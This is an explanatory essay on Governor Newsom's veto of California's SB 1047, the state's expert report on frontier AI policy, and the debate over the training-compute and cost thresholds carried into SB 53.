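# Newsom's SB 1047 Veto, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and the Thresholds in SB 53

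## SB 1047, the veto and the expert group that followed

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it selected models by their cost and size. He then asked three scholars to study how the state should approach such models. Exactly a year after the veto, and after they published their report, he signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Both bills used a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations to help determine which models and companies they covered.

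### Thresholds and training compute

A law that binds only some AI developers needs a rule for deciding which ones, and that rule is usually a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It gives examples from outside AI. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The kind of quantity measured, such as revenue, assets or number of users, is called the trigger.

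A threshold rule draws a sharp line through something that varies smoothly. A bank with $249 billion in assets is scarcely safer than one with $251 billion. The trigger is also very often a proxy. Regulators look at a bank's assets because they cannot directly measure how much damage its failure would do. The more loosely the proxy tracks the danger, the more often the rule misses dangerous cases (under-inclusion) or catches harmless ones (over-inclusion).

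For AI the most common trigger so far has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, billions of them and sometimes trillions. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens. In a forward pass the computers calculate the model's prediction of the next token; in a backward pass they work out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models improve with scale, puts the forward pass at about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass at twice that. The total gives a rule of thumb:

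training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 FLOP.

The factor of six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8, depending on how the model divides its computation internally. For the trillion-parameter model above, a factor of 5 gives 8.5 × 10^25 and a factor of 8 gives about 1.4 × 10^26, so the choice of factor can move a model across the legal threshold. This is less of a problem for the developer, who knows the model's exact design, than for an outsider working from a rough description.

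The number of operations can also be estimated from the hardware, using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of models, uses both methods but prefers to count operations, as above, when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically rest on assumptions. The hardware method does give a sense of scale. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about five weeks at a third of that speed.

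Neither method determines which operations to count. Developers usually train in stages: pretraining on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning on narrower data, and often reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Epoch records fine-tuning separately from the main total, but SB 53's count includes the later stages, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for deciding what to count and identified only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

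Lawmakers worry about what a model might do or help someone do, but they cannot know that before the model exists. They use training compute because it is available early, it is a number, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, bases the case for compute on these features and adds that outsiders can verify it, which is true in principle, though no government has yet built a system for doing so. He recommends compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because capability is already an imperfect proxy and compute is one step further removed. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly prefers thresholds tied to capabilities but accepts compute until better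 measures mature.

The 10^26 figure in SB 1047 had already appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted the match while the bill was still under debate. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

### What SB 1047 covered

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

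The cost condition counted only the computing used in training, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Developers were to make a reasonable assessment of that cost using average market prices for cloud computing when training began, even if they owned their chips and trained for less. Because the cost was the number of operations multiplied by a price, the cost and compute conditions coincided when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. At higher prices the compute condition determined whether the bill applied, and at lower prices the cost condition did. At 50 cents, for example, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The rule would therefore have loosened as computing became cheaper, without any amendment.

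The bill would also have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. However far it lowered the compute threshold, the bill would not have covered a newly trained model whose computing cost less than $100 million. The definition did not refer to the developer's revenue, the number of users or the model's capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought that September that the compute threshold probably missed the large models of the time but would catch the next generation.

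Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the ability to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which the bill defined to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

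SB 1047 also tied its penalties to training cost. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The developer of a model just over the cost threshold would therefore have faced a maximum penalty of about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, apart from any damages. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

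### From the veto to SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected, among other things, that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

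That phrase became the experts' brief. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office released *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which named the three people he had asked to help: Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college for computing and data science. By December the group was called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024) promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer, for the Governor and the Legislature to consider.

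The group released both versions on schedule. The draft came out on March 18, 2025, when the California Governor's Office invited public comment in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), and more than 60 submissions came in. The final report followed on June 17. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the Governor's Office presented it as an answer to a proposal then before Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But the report itself takes no position for or against any particular bill. It sets out principles that legislators could use, and its section on thresholds treats compute as, at most, a first filter.

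That section contains an error about SB 1047. After listing the Biden order and the EU's AI Act as examples of compute thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues write under "other approaches" that SB 1047 "used the monetary cost of training", with the line at $100 million. The enrolled bill used both cost and compute, and the veto message had correctly described the test as based on "the cost and number of computations". The shorthand is partly defensible, because the cost condition set SB 1047 apart from the order and would have been the deciding one whenever computing was cheap. But it omits the 10^26 threshold, so a reader who relied on it would think SB 53's compute threshold was new to California, when SB 53 had kept that part of SB 1047's test and dropped the cost condition.

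Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold, and applied its fuller duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Eighteen days earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report". In a statement published with the signing, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes credited the law with moving toward the report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify", but did not mention its thresholds.

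## The governor's case against thresholds based on cost and size

In a short letter to the State Senate explaining his veto, Newsom described the dispute over SB 1047 as a choice between regulating AI models based on the money and computation used to build them or based on the risks they actually pose, regardless of cost. He preferred to judge the risks. But he raised at least five separate objections in the letter, and addressing them would require different changes to the bill.

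| Newsom's objection | Change that would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so | Cover more models |
| A law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security | Cover more models, or say plainly what the law leaves out |
| The bill puts strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performs them | Cover fewer models, or fewer of their uses |
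| The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data | Regulate uses instead of models |
| The bill does not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities are heading | Do the analysis first, then write the rule |

Reporters had trouble summarizing the governor's argument. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill too broad. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported in one paragraph that he called it insufficiently broad, and in the next that he called it overly sweeping. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener objected that by the governor's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

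### Missing small models while burdening large ones

SB 1047 sorted models by size, measured in both operations and dollars. Lowering such a threshold can bring in dangerous small models, and raising it can exempt harmless large ones, but each change can make the other problem worse. Suppose developers have built ten very large models and a thousand small ones, and two models in each group are dangerous. A threshold between the groups covers two of the four dangerous models, along with eight harmless ones. Lowering it far enough to cover the other two could also bring in 998 harmless small models. Raising it far enough to exempt the eight harmless large models could also exempt the two dangerous ones.

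Newsom's objections were consistent because he regarded cost and compute as loose proxies for risk, and a rule based on a loose proxy can be both too broad and too narrow. But asking for a better number in the same rule would have been inconsistent.

A rule that answered both complaints would need information about each model beyond its size. Size could decide which developers must examine their models, and the results could decide which of them carry the full duties. A large model with no dangerous ability would then be exempt from those duties, while a small model would be covered if it showed such an ability or belonged to a field that lawmakers had listed as hazardous. Parts of such a rule already existed. The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold, but Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that Article 51 also allows regulators to classify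 a model below that threshold by its capabilities, using evidence such as benchmarks. Heim likewise concluded that capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds, and called for research on combining them.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 contained a "limited duty" exemption for models that developers could show lacked hazardous capabilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, its opponents forced that exemption out. If so, the opponents caused part of the burden on harmless large models that Newsom objected to.

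Under the combined rule, someone in the invented example would have to examine up to a thousand small models to find two dangerous ones, including models from start-ups and university laboratories. Examining only models in a list of hazardous fields would reduce the work, but it would miss any dangerous model outside those fields.

Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" is also not quite fair to SB 1047. The bill put duties on developers and on companies that supply computing power, not on functions, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would not have been subject to it. The complaint makes more sense if applied to developers, because the maker of a very large but harmless model would still have had to meet the bill's requirements, including the yearly audit.

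The worry about a false sense of security depends on the claim about small models, because if those models are safe, the public's confidence is justified. The same objection would apply to any partial law, including every AI bill Newsom signed that month. A partial law does damage mainly when people treat it as complete and stop there, and Newsom gave no evidence that they would have. Michael Cohen, a critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, suggested the usual approach of starting with rules on the bigger models and extending them later.

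Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said that leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. Newsom wanted something more specific, a study of how capabilities were developing. When the California Governor's Office announced that study on the day of the veto, it described the subject as "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". Newsom had faulted the bill for focusing only on the largest models, but the study he ordered in its place was to focus on the same ones.

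### Two kinds of smaller model

Newsom named no example of a smaller, specialized model that might be dangerous, and the phrase fits two quite different things.

A narrow scientific model, such as one that learns from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and then predicts or designs new ones, can be far smaller than a general language model and still be the most advanced in its field. President Biden's 2023 executive order accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times that amount, which was still less than 1/150 of SB 1047's compute threshold. At a dollar for 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's compute and cost thresholds coincided, its training would have cost about $600,000.

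The other is a compact general model, a chatbot with far fewer parameters than the leading ones. It performs well because its developer trained it efficiently, often by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. The researcher Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, read the veto this way and thought it prescient, because capabilities "that can cause havoc" would begin to appear in small models as more people copied the large laboratories' distillation methods.

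The two kinds call for different remedies. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold for a named field such as biological design, but they cannot do that for compact general models, which are not specific to any field. Lowering the general threshold would work only until developers learned to reach the same ability with less compute, and each reduction would also cover many harmless models.

The line between general and specialized models is blurred, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, so a developer can turn a small general model into a specialized one with little additional compute. Some general scientific models also handle biological sequences, but biology makes up only part of their training data, so the executive order's lower threshold would probably not have applied to them.

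Others read "smaller" as a remark about companies. Michigan Public (2024) paraphrased Newsom as saying that "smaller upstarts" could be just as disruptive. Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics. Her thanks are hard to reconcile with the letter, in which Newsom faults the bill for omitting small models.

### Sara Hooker's argument

In July 2024, almost three months before the veto, Hooker (2024) made a technical case for much of what Newsom later wrote. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the number of training operations is not a good measure of a model's risk and that a fixed threshold is not a good way to limit that risk. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of the language model company Cohere, and the laboratory turned her argument into a primer for policymakers,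 *The Limits of Thresholds*. Newsom's letter does not cite her, but her paper supports several of his objections in more detail than he gave.

Hooker tracked small models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test scores. The best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. She also noted that Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon model with 180 billion, and that Cohere's Aya 23 beat BLOOM, which had more than twenty times as many parameters.

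These comparisons show that developers were getting better at building small models, but they are weaker evidence about compute thresholds. A small model trained on much more text takes more compute to train than its size suggests. The comparisons also set newer small models against older large ones, so they do not show that the best small model of 2024 could match the best large model of 2024. A legislator would need to compare models from the same period to judge whether a compute threshold still picks out the most capable ones.

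Another argument is that models can improve through computation done after training, most of which adds little or nothing to the training total. A model can produce many answers and keep the best one, reason at length before replying, or look up documents. Hooker cites an estimate that the techniques studied so far improve a model's base performance by 5 to 20 times. Users can also put whole books into the prompt of a model that accepts long inputs, and Hooker notes that they could enter sensitive biological data the same way. A model may therefore become considerably more dangerous after its developer has correctly reported that it falls below the threshold.

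Hooker's paper also supports the complaint that thresholds catch harmless large models. A compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if one has had extensive safety training and the other none. A model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each of them, so a threshold could catch it for a reason unrelated to danger.

She was especially critical of the numbers themselves. No government had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 operations over a higher or lower figure, and no model in public use met the American threshold when she wrote. She warned that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative". This is the best version of Newsom's point about false security, since people see a law and assume that it applies to the AI they use. SB 1047 was somewhat less rigid than the thresholds she had in mind because its compute figure would be updated yearly.

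Newsom wanted the rule to follow from an empirical analysis of AI's trajectory, but Hooker doubts that anyone can produce one precise enough to set a threshold. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's compute and its error in predicting the next word of a text. These laws do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular ability, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably over a very wide range of compute, while others have improved erratically. If she is right, lawmakers could wait for a trajectory analysis and still not know where to set a threshold.

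Her own proposal was a moving threshold. Regulators would rank models on an index that combined compute with other measures, including tests for specific dangers such as biological weapons, and would examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent each year. They could rank general and specialized models separately, so that a leading biology model would rank high in its group even if a chatbot had used a thousand times more compute. She compared this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with incomes. The proposal would address both of Newsom's complaints about coverage better than SB 1047 did. But developers could not know before training whether a model would rank in the top group, because that depends on what other developers release. Regulators would also have to examine the top 5 to 10 percent even in a year without dangerous models.

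Dean Ball, a policy analyst, also argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips already had good reason to use compute efficiently, and that a legal threshold gives every developer another. The rule could then help break the link between compute and ability on which it relies.

### Regulating uses instead of models

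Newsom's remark about high-risk settings points toward a different kind of law, one that attaches duties to what people do with AI. The argument for such a law is that the same model can summarize a novel or help decide whether a hospital patient gets treatment, so the harm depends on the setting, which the hospital knows much better than the developer does. The Wall Street Journal's report of the veto, which Mowshowitz quotes, explained the governor's objection by noting that smaller models sometimes deal with electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may do low-risk work such as customer service. On this view, a small model is dangerous because of how people use it, which no measurement of the model would reveal.

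Hooker also offers some support for this argument. Companies rarely deploy a model by itself. They chain models together, connect them to tools and build products around them, and the risk depends on the whole system. The number of operations used to train one model is a poor measure of that risk.

Other opponents of the bill had made a related argument. Roll Call reported that eight Democrats in California's congressional delegation, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring harms already visible, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Newsom had meanwhile been signing laws that regulate particular uses of AI. One of them, SB 1120, requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to consider the patient's own medical history, and forbids the software from replacing the clinician's decision.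 These requirements apply whether the insurer's model used 10^22 operations or 10^26.

Mowshowitz thought this approach would fail against the dangers SB 1047 addressed. A sufficiently capable general model can do almost anything a user asks. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, the developer loses control over it, and a law about permitted uses will not stop a terrorist. He also argued that a rule about uses would burden "basic functions" far more than SB 1047 would have, because it would affect every ordinary business that uses AI. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared that worry and pointed to California's state contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

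The two sides were largely talking about different harms. Rules about uses work when the user is a known organization that wants to obey the law, such as an insurer, a hospital or an electric company. SB 1047's list of critical harms began with weapons that cause mass casualties, and whoever builds one is already breaking the law. The developer may be the last party a regulator can reach before the harm occurs. Newsom was right that the bill ignored high-risk uses, but regulating them would not have addressed the harms SB 1047 targeted, and California could have done both.

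### Whether Newsom meant it

Newsom discussed the bill publicly before he vetoed it. In mid-September 2024, he told an audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that he wanted to maintain California's dominance and innovation and also felt responsible for addressing "some of those more extreme concerns", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He told the newspaper that his view of such a bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was". Mowshowitz recalls that Newsom also worried about the bill's chilling effect on small developers. None of these reported remarks were about the bill's omission of small models.

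Few of the bill's supporters believed the reasons in Newsom's veto letter. Mowshowitz argued that a lower size threshold, or none, would obviously not have made Newsom more likely to sign, since he would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. He thought the real reason was some mixture of concern for industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, agreed that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. The policy researcher Miles Brundage observed that the bill exempted small models in order to spare small companies, so it was odd to criticize the bill for that exemption.

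The opponents' letters fit this account. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), lists liability, open source and the duty to build in a full shutdown among its major concerns. An online *Open Letter* to the governor warned of a chilling effect on investment and small business. Such groups would hardly have welcomed a bill that also covered smaller models. Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the bill could still be amended, and told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through the Legislature. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign.

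Mowshowitz's test assumes that the only way to cover small models was to add them to SB 1047 with all its duties. Someone who wanted a different law, with lighter duties that depended on risk, could sincerely reject both SB 1047 and a wider version of it. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar position in an extract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Newsom vetoes AI bill* (2024), where a person with knowledge of Newsom's thinking says that he wanted a framework covering models of all sizes and hoped to work on one the next year. The source is anonymous and presumably friendly, so the report is weak evidence of what Newsom privately believed, but it does make his position coherent. Politicians also often have several reasons for a decision, and lobbying can succeed by giving them an argument they find convincing.

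Newsom does not always do what technology companies want. The Los Angeles Times described his friendships with their founders and their large donations to his campaigns, but it also reported that in the year he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law against addictive social media feeds that an industry group whose members include Meta and Google had opposed.

Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047 than either side had in 2024. SB 53 imposed lighter duties than SB 1047, but it kept the 10^26 threshold and did not extend to small specialized models. Newsom signed it and said that it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive (California Governor's Office, 2025). He may have changed his mind, since the experts he appointed had by then accepted compute as a possible first filter. But if the omission of small models had been decisive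 in 2024, it should have troubled him again in 2025. The burden on developers seems more likely to have been the deciding reason, with the point about small models as a supporting argument.

Newsom's motives do not affect whether his point is true. Hooker had criticized compute thresholds before the veto, and her evidence would be just as good or bad if he had signed the bill. Her employer also had an interest in the subject, but that does not change the leaderboard scores. Motive does affect how much weight the veto letter carries by itself. Newsom gave no examples or data, so his word adds little to the argument. His claim that smaller models "may emerge" as equally dangerous was also only a forecast. Hooker was cautious too, writing that narrow scientific models at or near the executive order's biological threshold did not appear decidedly riskier than their predecessors. She took this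 as a sign that the government might have set that threshold too low.

The day after the veto, Wiener told Bloomberg (2024) that "this issue isn't going away". In his written statement, he said he looked forward to engaging with the governor's working group in the next session.

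## The case for thresholds based on compute and cost

In his veto letter, Newsom criticized SB 1047's threshold as a poor way to determine which models are dangerous. The main defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, and they defend it only as a first filter.

Two papers make this case at length. Heim and Leonie Koessler, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote one of them a few months before the veto. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument from a lawyer's point of view and directly discusses SB 1047's definition. Heim also co-wrote the second paper, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

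### A filter with closer tests behind it

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is only loosely related to a model's prediction error, as prediction error is to ability and ability is to risk. They therefore propose that a developer above the threshold notify the regulator and test its model, and that the test results determine which protections the model needs. Some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, could start immediately, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

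They also propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A count of operations can trigger a duty to notify, but requiring an expensive safeguard should depend on evidence about the model itself. Other regulation already works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does.

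Most AI rules in this scheme would have no compute threshold. Rules against discrimination in hiring would depend on how an employer uses a model, and copyright rules would apply to general models of every size. The scheme would regulate high-risk settings separately, so Newsom's complaint about those settings is not an objection to it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that compute should determine which models are evaluated, and that the evaluations should determine whether a developer may release them. This largely answers Hooker's point that thresholds catch harmless large models, because the developer of such a model would have to do little more than run a round of tests. Heim and Koessler thought her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for.

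The filter argument is weaker for the models that a threshold misses, because a dangerous model that gets through never receives the second look that a harmless model gets when the filter catches it. This is a reason to set the threshold low, but SB 1047 set it high. Heim and Koessler would explain this by saying that stricter duties, like SB 1047's, call for a higher threshold.

The earlier drafts of SB 1047 were closer to the two papers' design than the final bill was. Their limited duty exemption acted as the second step of a filter, since a developer could qualify for it before training or through tests afterwards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, lists removing the exemption among the committee's amendments. After that, even the developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to meet the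 full duties. The bill did let developers match their safeguards to the risks they found, but the two papers defend a lighter approach than the bill Newsom vetoed.

### Why a count of operations suits a filter

SB 1047 would have imposed its first duties before training began, so its threshold had to use a quantity that developers could know by then. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, and has commercial reasons to do so carefully, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Test results and user numbers come later. The timing matters most for security, because someone could steal a model's weights during training, before a threshold based on those later measures would require the developer to protect them.

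Proposals and laws differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler recommend following the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and counting only pretraining, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance uses pretraining compute. Fine-tuning adds little compute, at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. And other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so each version would need a new count. The EU's AI Act instead adds up the compute from everything that improves the model before release. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning at 30 percent of the main one, well above what ordinary fine-tuning used.

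Heim and Koessler think the remaining differences matter little because compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 percent disagreement about a model's total equals roughly seven weeks of growth. This is a fair answer for a legislator deciding which generation of models to cover, but it does not help a developer whose count comes to 9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold.

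In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, comments sent to the governor's experts and published through the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) expected few borderline cases. Developers' totals often differ by factors of ten, so most developers would know whether they were above or below a threshold.

Outsiders can check a count of operations, at least roughly. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips for billing. Pistillo and colleagues note that a regulator could convert those hours into operations, and Heim and Koessler add that nobody would have to reveal the model's design or data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, written while the bill was still in the Senate, describes obligations for cloud companies. By June, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters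 to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and keep the records for seven years.

This check is limited because chip-hours show only the most a customer could have computed, and the useful total depends on how efficiently the customer ran the chips. A developer with its own data centers also has no supplier whose records could be compared with its figures.

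Compute is also harder to game than a test result. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model, whereas it could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less capable. Pistillo and colleagues concede that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes possible evasions and recommends fixes, but still concludes that lawmakers use these thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

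The defenders also value a high threshold because it exempts many developers. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, developers had trained more than 200 models with over 10^23 operations, but no known model exceeded 10^26, roughly five times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. A university laboratory or start-up could tell immediately that the bill did not apply to it, whereas under a threshold based on ability it would first have to test its model.

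### The dollar test

Computing gets cheaper over time, so smaller and smaller developers can afford a fixed number of operations. Pistillo and colleagues give this as the reason for combining a compute threshold with a cost threshold, and cite SB 1047 as an example. In June 2024, the Assembly committee responded to critics that the bill's requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups".

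A hypothetical model trained with just over 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, which were common in 2024, shows how the two tests interacted. The H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so this example assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak.

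10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill covers the model, but below about $1.44 the cost falls under $100 million and the model is not covered. The assumed $2 price is reasonable for 2024, since Heim and Koessler used $1.80 per hour for an H100 and called that "rather optimistic". At their price the run costs $125 million.

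Yet Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million. At $1.80 per hour, that buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip must have performed about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The difference between $125 million and $70 million comes entirely from how efficiently the chips ran. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

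Because SB 1047 calculated training costs from average market prices, a company could not avoid the threshold by negotiating a discount. But the definition did not specify how much useful work to expect from an hour of chip time. Two companies could therefore have trained equally large models at the same market price per hour, and only one might have crossed the threshold because the other had better engineers. That makes the threshold hard to defend as a measure of risk, though it makes some sense as a measure of expense.

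Falling prices would have loosened the rule quickly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If rental prices followed that trend, the $139 million run would cost $100 million after about a year. They point out that cheaper computing lets more people build a model of a given size but does not make the model any safer. A regulator who raises the compute threshold to exempt those developers accepts more risk, and the dollar test would in effect have raised it automatically as prices fell.

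### How the definition changed

The April 8, 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a 2024 model above that threshold on common benchmarks of general performance. The next version, of April 16, kept this clause and was renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 with the clause still in it.

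The first Assembly amendments, on June 5, deleted the clause and added the $100 million condition. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four later rounds of amendment, and the final text does not contain the clause.

| Version (2024) | Newly trained models covered | What could move the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 8 and 16 | Above 10^26 operations, or expected to perform like a 2024 model above 10^26 | Better training methods, automatically |
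| June 5 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Computing prices; inflation |
| June 18 committee proposal | The same | Also a new Frontier Model Division, which could reset the compute figure from 2027 |
| Final text | The same | The Government Operations Agency instead of the division, with a board's approval |

The California Legislature gave no reason for the deletion in the amended text of June 5. The most likely reason is concern about small companies, since the same amendment added the dollar condition and the committee defended that condition on those grounds two weeks later.

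The clause would have reached small companies before long. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that improvements in methods for training language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. That is four doublings in three years, so by 2027 a developer might have matched the 2024 standard with one-sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. If computing also became cheaper at the rate above, matching the $139 million run would have cost about $3 million. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma, because a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of ability, but doing so covers more and more developers with few resources.

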